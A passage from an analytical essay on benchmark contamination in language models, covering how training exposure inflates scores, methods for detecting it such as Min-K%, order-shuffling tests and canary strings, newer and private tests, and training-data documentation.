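If all four hold, a reader who sees a score of 65% can't tell how much of it would carry over to new problems, or whether a model that scored 60% would do better on them.

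Researchers have deliberately raised scores through exposure many times, but there is less evidence that exposure distorts comparisons between leading models, because outsiders can't see what those models trained on. Zhang and colleagues mention a small test of GPT-4 on Codeforces problems, in which the model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 100% to zero. Equal exposure may still distort a comparison, since Singh and colleagues found that contamination seems to affect models of different sizes differently.

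### Learning is supposed to come from data

One objection is that a model gets all its abilities from its training data, so it makes little sense to count exposure to that data against it. Zhang and colleagues largely agree. They call train-test overlap "not necessarily a negative" and say their aim is to measure generalization, meaning how well a model handles material unlike its training data.

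The argument survives this, because it needs only a difference between two gains:

inflation = (gain on the test) − (gain on new problems).

If training on a subject raises both the benchmark score and performance on new problems by ten points, the score is not inflated and remains as informative as before. But a reader can't see the gain on new problems. Spiesberger and colleagues' MBPP experiments show how badly the benchmark score alone can mislead. Averaged over both halves of the benchmark, the model trained on exact copies scored about 56% and the one trained on semantic duplicates about 54%. On HumanEval, a related benchmark, the first scored 49.2% and the second 67.0%.

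HumanEval is only a rough stand-in for new problems, but someone who saw only the MBPP scores would choose the first model, which scored two points higher on MBPP and 18 points lower on HumanEval. Both models had trained on material that overlapped with the same half of MBPP, so to choose well, a reader would need to know the kind of overlap as well as the amount.

Rogers makes a related point about chess. In 2023 people were surprised that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. The source of the skill doesn't matter to someone who wants an opponent, but it matters a lot to a researcher drawing conclusions about language models in general, because the finding may only be that the training data contained many chess games.

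### Users with familiar problems

Many users bring a model common problems. A programmer who needs a function to flatten a list doesn't care whether the model has seen a hundred such functions, and may even prefer that it has. For this user, a score obtained with some exposure could be more realistic than one obtained without it.

That is true if the user's problems are about as familiar to the model as the test questions are. In the earlier example, Model B had seen 30% of the test questions and would get 90% of familiar questions right but only 55% of the others. If a share *f* of a user's own problems is familiar to B, its accuracy on them will be

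0.55 + 0.35*f*.

For a user with *f* = 0.30, this comes to 65.5%, which is B's published score. For a user with *f* = 0.05, it comes to about 57%, and Model A, with 60% on problems it has never seen, would be the better choice. B is better only for users who have more than one familiar problem in every seven.

So people whose problems are familiar to the model also need to know how much it has seen of both the test and their own work. They may be able to guess how familiar their own work is. A student who asks about textbook exercises can assume that the model has seen many of them, and an engineer working on a company's private code can assume that it has seen little or none of that code. Neither can guess how much of a benchmark was in the developer's corpus.

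### Large gaps between models

Unknown exposure isn't unlimited exposure. Suppose a model scores *S* on a test and has seen a share *e* of the questions. At most, exposure made it answer every one of those correctly. If the questions it has seen are no easier than the rest, its accuracy *b* on new problems is therefore at least

b ≥ (S − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose Model C scores 95% and Model D scores 40%. For C to be no better than D on new problems, it must have seen at least

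e = (0.95 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.92

of the test, or 11 of every 12 questions, and got all of them right. If D had seen some questions too, its true accuracy would probably be below 40% and C would need to have seen even more. A reader who has reason to think that C's developer filtered its data reasonably well can conclude that C is better, without any precise overlap figure. If the scores were 65% and 60%, exposure to one question in eight would be enough to account for the gap.

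This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses every score from a closed model, but it has two weaknesses. First, accidental exposure can be large, as when exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic test ended up in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Second, the formula covers only exposure to particular questions, while practice with a test's format or type of task can affect performance on every question. The 19-point lead on GSM8K that almost disappeared in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study shows that even a wide gap can be unreliable. A reader needs at least a rough idea of how much the developer trained for the test before relying on such a gap.

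### Whether disclosure would be enough

Outsiders sometimes detect exposure from a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that the research organization Transluce found Claude 3.5 had "solved" some broken capture-the-flag tasks by giving memorized answers. In these security exercises, the solver has to find a hidden string of text. A correct answer to a broken task points to memorization because the model couldn't have worked it out, but it doesn't show how many of the working tasks the model also solved from memory.

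Sainz and colleagues speculated that a model might gain no advantage from training on a benchmark it can't recite. If so, outsiders could check for recitation without needing to know the training data. Later experiments count against this. In Spiesberger and colleagues' study, training on half of the MuSR murder mysteries raised scores just as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on and so could not have recited.

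Writing new test questions doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) argues that a new test may still closely resemble something in the training data, and that nobody had a good method for comparing the two beyond finding exact matches. The training data may also include text that isn't on the public web.

These are reasons to want the training data, but having it would not remove all uncertainty about a score. Zhang and colleagues compare overlap figures to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with estimates. Model B's 65.5% on 1,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 62.6% to 68.4%. This interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, so it does not include the 55% that B would get on new ones. If B's developer also disclosed that B had seen 30% of the questions, a reader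 could use the formula above to put B's accuracy on new questions somewhere between 51% and 65.5%. The bottom of that range assumes that B got every familiar question right, and the top assumes that exposure had no effect.

The new range contains the right answer but is too wide to show whether B is better than A. A list of the 300 questions would be far more useful, because readers could then exclude those questions.

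The usefulness of disclosure also depends on how well the developer searches for overlap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that overlap statistics would have shown that overlap contributed significantly to GPT-4's Codeforces result, but they also write that OpenAI had claimed there was no contamination. Common string-matching filters removed less than 7% of the semantic duplicates of Codeforces problems that Spiesberger and colleagues had confirmed, so a developer could honestly report a figure that is too low.

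### Proofs that no corpus contained

Mathematics is the hardest case for the argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

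No corpus contained this proof, because nobody had found one before. AI agents are also solving less famous problems. *Claude accelerates protein design* mentions that every month they solve several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had been open for decades. The objection is that if a model can do this, it is odd to worry that it got its benchmark scores by remembering the answers.

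Claude's proof of the hypothesis makes it hard to maintain Rogers and Luccioni's 2023 claim that a language model's new knowledge has to come from sources people have created, so that computation can take it only as far as its data goes. Claude had presumably trained on a great deal of earlier work about the hypothesis, just as any mathematician who attempted it would have read some, but that work did not contain the proof.

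Evidence of a model's ability on harder problems can make a high score easier to believe. A model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would presumably solve nearly all of GSM8K's grade-school math problems without having seen them, so exposure could raise its score only slightly.

Anyone can check a proof from Claude without knowing how Claude found it, and if the proof is correct, it establishes the result. Someone can check the answers on a benchmark just as easily, but readers want the score to predict how the model will do on other questions. Correct answers support that prediction only if the model didn't already know them.

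A score also measures how often a model succeeds, while the proof is a single success. People heard about the proof because it worked, so it doesn't show how often similar attempts fail. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. A model taking a benchmark normally gets no such help. Suppose two models score 78% and 74% on a test of medical diagnosis, and both have proved new theorems. The theorems don't help a hospital tell whether the four-point gap comes from better diagnosis or from case reports in one model's training data. Anthropic notes that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where people can check the results relatively quickly. Success there is weaker evidence about fields such as medicine, where checking often takes longer.

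### A disputed discovery in biology

Checking a proof can show that it is correct but can't show that it is new. Nobody would doubt that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new, but a more obscure result might already be in an overlooked paper or an unpublished draft. This possibility was the central issue in a dispute over a discovery in biology.

Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a gene-editing tool that grew out of an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours on the search. They started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), chose 3,500 candidate systems, and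 wrote reports on 20 of them.

One report described a known enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a partner gene and a long array of repeated DNA, in units of about 200 letters. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre told CNN that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively while completing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, and had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, which Anthropic denies. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September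 2026) reported that the company said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't demonstrate it. He thinks it's more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who was not involved, pointed out that four of the six authors of Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists.

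*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage, et al.) offers records of the agents' sessions as evidence. The records show Claude looking directly at the DNA sequences and recognizing the unusual repeats. The paper also links this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

The records are good evidence of how the search went, but they can't show what Claude had learned beforehand. A model that had read about such arrays might be quicker to notice one or to think it worth reporting. Coincidence is also plausible, since the pattern is in the viral DNA and Anthropic's agents could presumably have found it independently, as Mestre did. No public evidence shows that his drafts were in Claude's training data.

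Outsiders can't determine whether Claude found the pattern independently. Mestre's work was unpublished, so, as Recul points out, nobody could compare the two findings, and only Anthropic can search Claude's training data for his drafts. Biologists don't need that data to test whether the array exists or what it does.

### How much a reader needs to know

How much a reader must know about exposure to interpret a score depends on what the score is meant to support. The claim that no score can be interpreted without this knowledge is therefore too strong.

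Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, draw a similar line for research that uses closed models. They think a closed model can show that something is possible or produce a solution people can check, such as a mathematical proof, but that current closed models are unsuitable for most evaluation or comparison. Their main reasons have little to do with exposure. Companies change their models, sometimes without notice, and accuracy on one test of prime numbers varied by up to 60% between two 2023 versions of the same models. A chat product may also include web search or other tools, so its score may not reflect the language model alone.

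Another problem is unknown overlap, which they call "a substantial confound". It also affects downloadable models if their training data is private. Their summary rates downloadable models as sufficient for evaluation and comparison, which seems too generous unless the overlap is known or unlikely to matter.

They also say that a closed model's high performance can prove that a system is able to do a task at a certain level. But if the evidence is a benchmark score and the answers had leaked, the score proves only that the system can produce those answers.

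| Claim | What a reader needs to know about exposure |
|---|---|
| This proof is correct | Nothing, because anyone can check the proof |
| One model is far better than another on new problems | A rough upper limit on how much of the test the stronger model had seen, and whether it had practised the task more |
| One model is slightly better than another on new problems | How the two models' exposure differs, preferably question by question |
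| A model will solve about 65% of new problems | How much exposure it had, and how far that raised its score |
| A model found a result independently | Whether the training data contained the result in any form |
| A model has an ability that nothing in its data taught it | Everything in the data that could have taught it |

The last claim is the hardest to support. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody can support it for a closed model, and that even for open models researchers lack a method for tracing an ability back to the data. Benchmark scores are mostly used to support the claims in the middle of the table, that one model is somewhat better than another or will succeed at a certain rate. For those claims, Zhang and colleagues are right that a score needs to be reported with information about exposure.

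## Tests that try to avoid or detect exposure

Researchers have tried several alternatives to inspecting a model's training data. Some try to infer what the model trained on from its behaviour. Others write questions too recent to be in the training data, or keep their questions secret.

### Completing a test item from memory

The most direct check is to show a model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, do this twice for each item, with one prompt that names the benchmark and one that doesn't. If naming the benchmark brings the model's continuation closer to the original text, the model has probably seen the item.

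A long word-for-word continuation is strong evidence of exposure, because a model would almost never produce one by chance. Failure to produce one proves little, because exposure can raise a model's score on questions it can't recite, as the MuSR experiments showed.

Filling in a short gap is much weaker evidence. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 513 MMLU questions. They hid either a wrong answer option or the longest word in the question, and asked each model to restore it. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorized and compared this with chance rates of 5% or less.

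Those chance rates assume blind guessing, but the rest of the question often makes the missing word easy to guess. One MMLU question asks which of four things is not an example of connective tissue. The longest word is "connective", and a model that knows some anatomy has a good chance of guessing it. Wrong options are harder to guess, and the models restored only 14.2% of them exactly. Even some of those are predictable, such as combinations of "True" and "False".

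DeepSeek-R1's results also look like the product of a software fault. The model never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it produced at least half the words of the hidden option 76.6% of the time, more than any other model. In Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, it also answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so their program was probably misreading its long answers. They instead interpret the frequent partial matches without exact ones as an unusual form of memorization.

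### Looking for unlikely words

*Membership inference* means using a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known method called Min-K%. It is based on the hypothesis that a text the model has not seen usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer.

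The method takes the *k*% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20. In a ten-token sentence, the score therefore depends on the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is

(ln 0.01 + ln 0.04) / 2 ≈ −3.9.

If the model had given them 0.10 and 0.20, the score would be about −2.0, and the method would rate the sentence as more likely to have been in the training data.

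Researchers usually measure such methods by *AUC*, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method has 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events. The training texts in WikiMIA date from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later.

The difference in dates confounds the comparison, because a program can often recognize a recent article by its words alone. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets of this kind. On all eight, simple programs that had no access to a language model beat the best published methods. On WikiMIA, a program that only counted words identified 94.7% of the older articles while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones.

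Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, removed this flaw by using models whose developers had published both the training data and the order in which it was used. For each Pythia model, they took a copy from partway through training and compared text it had already been trained on with text that came later. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only in whether the model had been trained on them. Word-counting programs could no longer tell the groups apart, and neither could any of six published methods. Min-K% had an AUC between 0.489 and 0.502.

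The experiment tested models with at most 7 billion parameters on ordinary text that they had mostly seen once. Benchmark questions may appear many times, which should make them easier to detect. Still, the result removes most of the reason to trust Min-K% on a single test item. Rewording makes detection even harder. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% averaged 0.56 to 0.62 on original passages of different lengths and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases.

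Stronger methods exist, but outsiders can rarely use them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models on similar data to learn how predictable each text normally is. Their method worked on pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Repeating this for a frontier model would require a similar corpus and enough computing power to train many models.

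*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes the more basic objection that no one can fairly accuse a developer without knowing how often the method raises false alarms. Finding that rate requires knowing how the same model would behave on the text if it had never trained on it, and no such model exists. A developer can always reply that the text was easy to predict.

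### Testing for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for exposure by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their original order than in shuffled orders. The original order is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the benchmark file should not favor it, however easy or familiar the questions are. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

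The basic test joins the questions into one long text and measures the probability that the model gives it. It then shuffles the questions and measures again, many times over. The result is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders that the model rates above the published one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of them. Then *p* = 1/100, because if the model had never seen the file, each of the 100 orders would have the same 1% chance of ranking first.

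Much smaller values of *p* would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues split the questions into about 50 groups and shuffle within each one. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A *t*-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. A slight preference for the published order is enough to give a very small *p* if it recurs across many groups.

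They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten known test sets, to see how many copies of a set the test needs to detect it. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with *p* between 0.16 and 0.48. For sets that appeared ten times, *p* was below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, the test detected some sets that appeared twice and became reasonably reliable at about four copies.

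*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* reports tests of four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and finds little evidence of widespread test set contamination. The strongest evidence was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy (*p* = 0.001). The paper advises caution about this result too, because dozens of tests are fairly likely to produce a low *p*-value by chance.

The method's main advantage is its control of false alarms, but this holds only if the published order is arbitrary. The researchers excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test had flagged them for two models that couldn't have seen them. One was from the GPT-2 family, which is older than MMLU, and the other had trained only on biomedical papers. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. It detects only copies of the file in its original order,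 so it would miss reworded questions, single leaked items and a shuffled file. A positive result doesn't show how much the copies raised the score.

Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, test for exposure to individual multiple-choice questions by shuffling the answer options. Four options have 24 possible orders, and the method flags a question if the model assigns the highest probability to the published order. They trained Llama 2 7B on 500 MMLU questions, then used the method to classify 1,000 questions as seen or unseen. It classified 71% correctly after one training pass and 91% after ten.

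If the order of options were arbitrary, the method should wrongly flag about 1 unseen question in 24, or 4%. Their figures for a single pass imply it flagged about 20% of the questions they hadn't used. Either many questions have a natural order of options, such as numbers from small to large, or Llama 2 had already seen some of MMLU in pretraining. The researchers then ranked 35 open models by the share of questions flagged, with Alibaba's Qwen models at the top, but that share is not a direct measure of how many questions leaked.

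### Detection after post-training

Most of these methods look for text that a model gives unusually high probability, and modern post-training changes those probabilities. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on questions from six benchmarks and tested ten detectors on them. Several detectors could at first separate the leaked questions from the rest fairly well. After the models were further trained with reinforcement learning on other material, those detectors did much worse, and some did no better than chance.

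The inflated scores mostly remained. On average, a Qwen model still scored 5 points higher than one trained the same way without the leaked questions, and a Llama model scored 6 points higher. When the researchers instead added the questions in a final round of fine-tuning, almost every detector performed near chance. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't been trained on, so the leaked ones no longer stood out.

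These leaks happened during fine-tuning, so the experiments don't directly measure how well leaked questions can be detected after pretraining. There is little reason to expect better detection in that case, since a stray copy of a question in pretraining leaves a weaker trace to begin with and the model then goes through post-training.

Questions used in reinforcement learning are a separate problem, because that stage doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that existing detectors did little better than chance on such questions. They proposed Self-Critique, which asks a model to solve a problem, shows it its own solution and asks for a different one. The method then compares how the model's uncertainty changes from token to token in the two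 answers. If the patterns are nearly the same, the model was probably trained on the problem.

Self-Critique improved AUC by up to 30%. That is promising, but the main tests used models with 7 billion parameters, and some test sets were very small. An annual set of AIME problems has only 30 questions, and the researchers leaked half of them. A model might also repeat itself because a problem has only one obvious solution.

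### Canary strings

Canary strings are codes that let developers filter benchmark files out of training data. They began with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a LessWrong post, BIG-bench's unique string of hexadecimal digits was meant to appear both in the tasks and in discussions of the benchmark.

Other benchmarks adopted the idea, and many included BIG-bench's code within a longer code of their own. A developer who filters for the original code also removes those benchmarks, even without knowing about them. The scheme works only if developers choose to filter and people keep the code when they copy a question.

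Several models were evidently trained on documents containing the code. A post titled *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reliably reproduce the code, and concludes that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data. The follow-up post on canary strings adds Claude Opus 4.5 and lists GPT-4 and two older Claude models as earlier cases.

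A model can't guess a code of 32 random hexadecimal digits, because there are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possibilities. Unless the model found the code through a search tool or in its prompt, reproducing it proves that the code was in the training data, but not that any test question was or that any score rose. The code also appears in blog posts about evaluation, and many benchmarks share it, so nobody can tell from the code alone which documents the model read.

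According to the follow-up post, Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed that the company chooses not to filter by canary strings and uses other methods. In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Orr wrote that Google removes text that includes benchmark questions, whether or not it contains a canary string. The commenter called this stronger than filtering by canary string, though not perfect, and said they would do both. A filter of this kind could remove every BIG-bench question and still leave many pages that contain the canary string.

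Each filter catches pages the other misses. A search for question text finds a question that someone pasted into a forum without the code. This search can't find questions from a benchmark that the developer left off its list, and it may miss reworded ones. A search for the code removes a labelled page however its questions are worded. Using both filters takes little extra work, and Google has given no public reason in this exchange for using only one.

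The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain because, according to its system card, Anthropic dropped documents with canary strings. The post's writer declined to guess at the cause, but perhaps some copies of the code had unusual formatting or entered the training data at a stage the filter didn't cover.

To get better evidence from canary strings, Zhang, Das and colleagues propose choosing a string at random from a large set before publication, then comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probabilities it assigns to the others. If the model never saw the chosen string, the chance that it ranks first among 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. The model doesn't have to recite the string, so this method could detect fainter traces of exposure. Each benchmark would need its own string, because BIG-bench's has been shared so widely that it no longer identifies any one benchmark.

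### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. LiveCodeBench gathers programming contest problems with their dates, so testers can restrict scoring to problems from after a model's *cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. LiveBench, which covers several subjects, regularly adds new questions.

New questions protect well against copied answers but less well against semantic duplicates. A developer may also add material in post-training that is newer than its announced pretraining cutoff.

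Researchers also use dates to detect exposure. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench problems published after their training cutoffs, which suggested that they had memorized earlier ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had another model reword 400 of the problems without changing their solutions, and the drop largely disappeared.

They found the same contrast with scientific papers. When they blanked out some terms in abstracts and asked models to fill them in, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers from after their training cutoffs, and three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on a second set. But when a language model wrote multi-step problems based on mathematics and physics papers, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on the later papers.

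Accuracy before and after a cutoff is therefore an unreliable test for exposure. A model may have been trained on every paper behind a set of questions and still show no drop in accuracy after the cutoff, if the questions no longer resemble the training text. The researchers confirmed part of this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They picked 40 papers from that data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones.

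Scores can also drop after a model's training cutoff without any leak. Zhang, Dev and colleagues saw a drop on multiple-choice questions about news events, but a model should do worse on events after its cutoff anyway, because it can't know about them. Question difficulty can also change over time. The researchers suggest that questions from later papers may have been easier, which could have hidden a small drop.

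The same drift makes renewed tests hard to compare over time. If one model scores 62% on January's questions and another scores 65% on June's, the second model may be better or the June questions may have been easier. Running both models on the June questions would fix this, but that isn't always possible. When Zhang, Dev and colleagues wanted to repeat the LiveCodeBench tests, Gemini 1.5 and a DeepSeek model had already been retired.

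The newest models are the hardest to test in this way, because few questions are more recent than their training data. With 100 new questions and a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way, far more than the usual gap between leading models. Evaluators could wait for more questions to narrow the interval, but developers may release newer models in the meantime.

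### Private tests

A private test can keep the same questions for years, which makes scores easier to compare. But outsiders have to rely on whoever holds the questions, because they can't look for wrong answers or broken tasks, check whether the questions resemble public material, or confirm that no developer has seen them in advance. Secrecy also doesn't prevent models from being trained on questions in the same format, as the results on GPQA showed.

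OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the usual choice in running a test. Either the company gives the testers its model and risks losing valuable property, or the testers send the company their questions and risk giving away the test. Companies often promise not to keep the questions, but the testers can't easily check.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to test a model without showing Google the questions or showing the testers the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests that put both the questions and the weights in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that its material stayed private.

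The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and older ones. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, tested it with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts of its own. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, required both sides to approve the code before it ran. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had rehearsed a similar procedure in 2024, but with a public model and public data.

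The pilot is an advance for private tests because testers can now reuse their questions on later models without showing them to the developer. They still have to trust that the enclave, which ran on Google's own cloud, works as designed. Readers of the results still have to trust the testers, since the questions remain secret.

A double-blind test also doesn't show what the model was already trained on. If Gemini's training data contained semantic duplicates of the prompts, or thousands of exercises in the same format, the score would be as inflated as on a public benchmark. The arrangement even makes such exposure harder to discover, because Google can't search its training data for questions it hasn't seen, and the testers don't have access to that data.

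## Documents and laws that describe training data

If Google had published Gemini's training data, the testers in the double-blind pilot could have searched it for their own questions. Most developers publish at most a description of their data. The European Union has required such a description since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. An evaluator needs a description that shows how much of a given test a model has seen, but most existing forms were designed for other readers.

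### Datasheets, data statements and an early audit

In 2018 researchers proposed two standard forms for documenting a dataset. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed *data statements* for language datasets. In a data statement, the dataset's creators explain why they chose the texts, which varieties of language the texts contain, and who wrote and labelled them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets*, named after the sheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, the creators answer questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, suitable uses and maintenance.

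Both forms work well for a dataset that a small team has put together by hand, because the team knows who wrote the entries and what instructions the writers had. Nobody knows who wrote the 3.7 billion web pages in Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* likewise notes that web crawls are hard to document systematically in a fixed form, and suggests listing a crawl's largest web domains as a partial solution.

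A crawl can still have a datasheet. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) includes one that details its filtering rules. An evaluator can learn from it what kinds of pages were removed, but not whether a particular test question was on a page that was kept. A datasheet for the benchmark is more useful for this purpose, because if it records where the questions came from and when, an evaluator knows what to look for in a model's training data.

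In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a web corpus of about 175 billion tokens that Google had used to train its T5 models. They counted which websites the text came from and found that a lot of it came from unexpected places, such as patents and US military sites. They also found test examples from other people's benchmarks. The auditors needed the text itself to find those examples. A description of Google's filtering rules could not have revealed them, because Google's own staff might not have known about them.

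### Releasing the whole corpus

Soldaini and colleagues define openness as sharing the data and documenting how they made it. They started with about 200 terabytes of raw text and cut it to 11 terabytes, or three trillion tokens. About 81% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from GitHub, Reddit, scientific papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia.

They also released their software, so an evaluator can check the corpus against a test that didn't exist when they made it. The software uses a *Bloom filter*, a compact record of a set of texts, which starts as a row of *m* zeros. For each test item, *k* hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program changes the digits there to 1. It then runs the same functions on every passage in the corpus. If any of a passage's positions still holds a 0, the passage is not one of the test items.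 If all of them hold a 1, it probably is, although other items may have filled those positions by accident. For *n* test items, the chance of such a false alarm is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

For MMLU's 14,042 questions, a filter with 40 bits per question and 28 hash functions takes up 70 kilobytes. Each passage checked has about a 4.5 in a billion chance of a false match, so checking one passage from each of Dolma's 4.4 billion documents would produce about 20 false matches. Soldaini and colleagues report that a different filtering job took 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, a machine with 192 processors would get through the finished corpus in about seven hours. However, the method finds only passages identical to those added to the filter, so it would miss a copy with one changed letter.

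The team also documented a kind of exposure that evaluators could not find by searching the text, and so could not otherwise take into account. To choose their filters, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on differently filtered text and compared the results on eight test datasets, including HellaSwag. They kept the combination of rules that performed best. Choosing filters this way is a form of training on the test task, though the effect is probably small because the rules are general, such as dropping paragraphs that don't end in punctuation.

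### Searching an open corpus

Searching a whole corpus for every new test is slow, so researchers have built indexes. *What's In My Big Data?*, a set of tools from 2023, counts and searches text in several open corpora. Infini-gram, from 2024, finds word sequences of any length. It uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

All copies of a phrase are next to each other in this list, just as words with the same first letters are next to each other in a dictionary. The program compares the phrase with the entry in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. For a corpus the size of Dolma, the number of steps is about

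log₂(3.06 × 10¹²) ≈ 41.5,

so it takes about 42 steps to find the first copy and as many again to find the last. The distance between the two gives the number of copies. An evaluator could run every question in MMLU through such an index quickly.

OLMoTrace, from 2025, starts from an Olmo model's answer and finds long runs of words in it that also appear in the training data, along with the documents that contain them. If a worked solution matches a training document for several sentences, the evaluator has good reason to suspect that the model recalled the solution. A one-letter multiple-choice answer is too short for this to work.

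These tools match exact words, so they miss reworded questions and other semantic duplicates. They can also miss text that is formatted differently, such as a formula written in typesetting code in the test and in ordinary symbols in the corpus. The index must also cover the same data the model was trained on. Dolma has gone through several versions, and an index of pretraining text doesn't include post-training data. A search that finds nothing shows only that those exact words are not in the indexed text.

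### Degrees of open data

*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, distinguishes four things a developer can publish, whereas people often describe a model's training data as either open or closed. The last column of the table adds what each one offers an evaluator.

| What the developer publishes | Main use, according to Blankvoort | What an evaluator can learn about a test |
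|---|---|---|
| List of data sources | Assessing rights | Whether the test or its source material could be in the data |
| Exact data mixture | Theoretical evaluation | How much weight each source had in training |
| Filtering method | Replication | Whether the developer tried to remove test items, and how |
| Full dataset | Open-source development | Which test items are in the data |

Any one of the four satisfies the index. An evaluator may therefore be able to search one "open-data" model's data for test questions but get only a list of sources for another. Blankvoort warns that such a model may lack the details a particular user needs.

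Many developers also build on models that others have already fine-tuned. Blankvoort argues that the resulting model is truly open only if every dataset in the chain is public, and reports that developers who claim full openness often leave parts of the chain undisclosed. An evaluator who searches only the last developer's data could miss a test that an earlier developer trained on.

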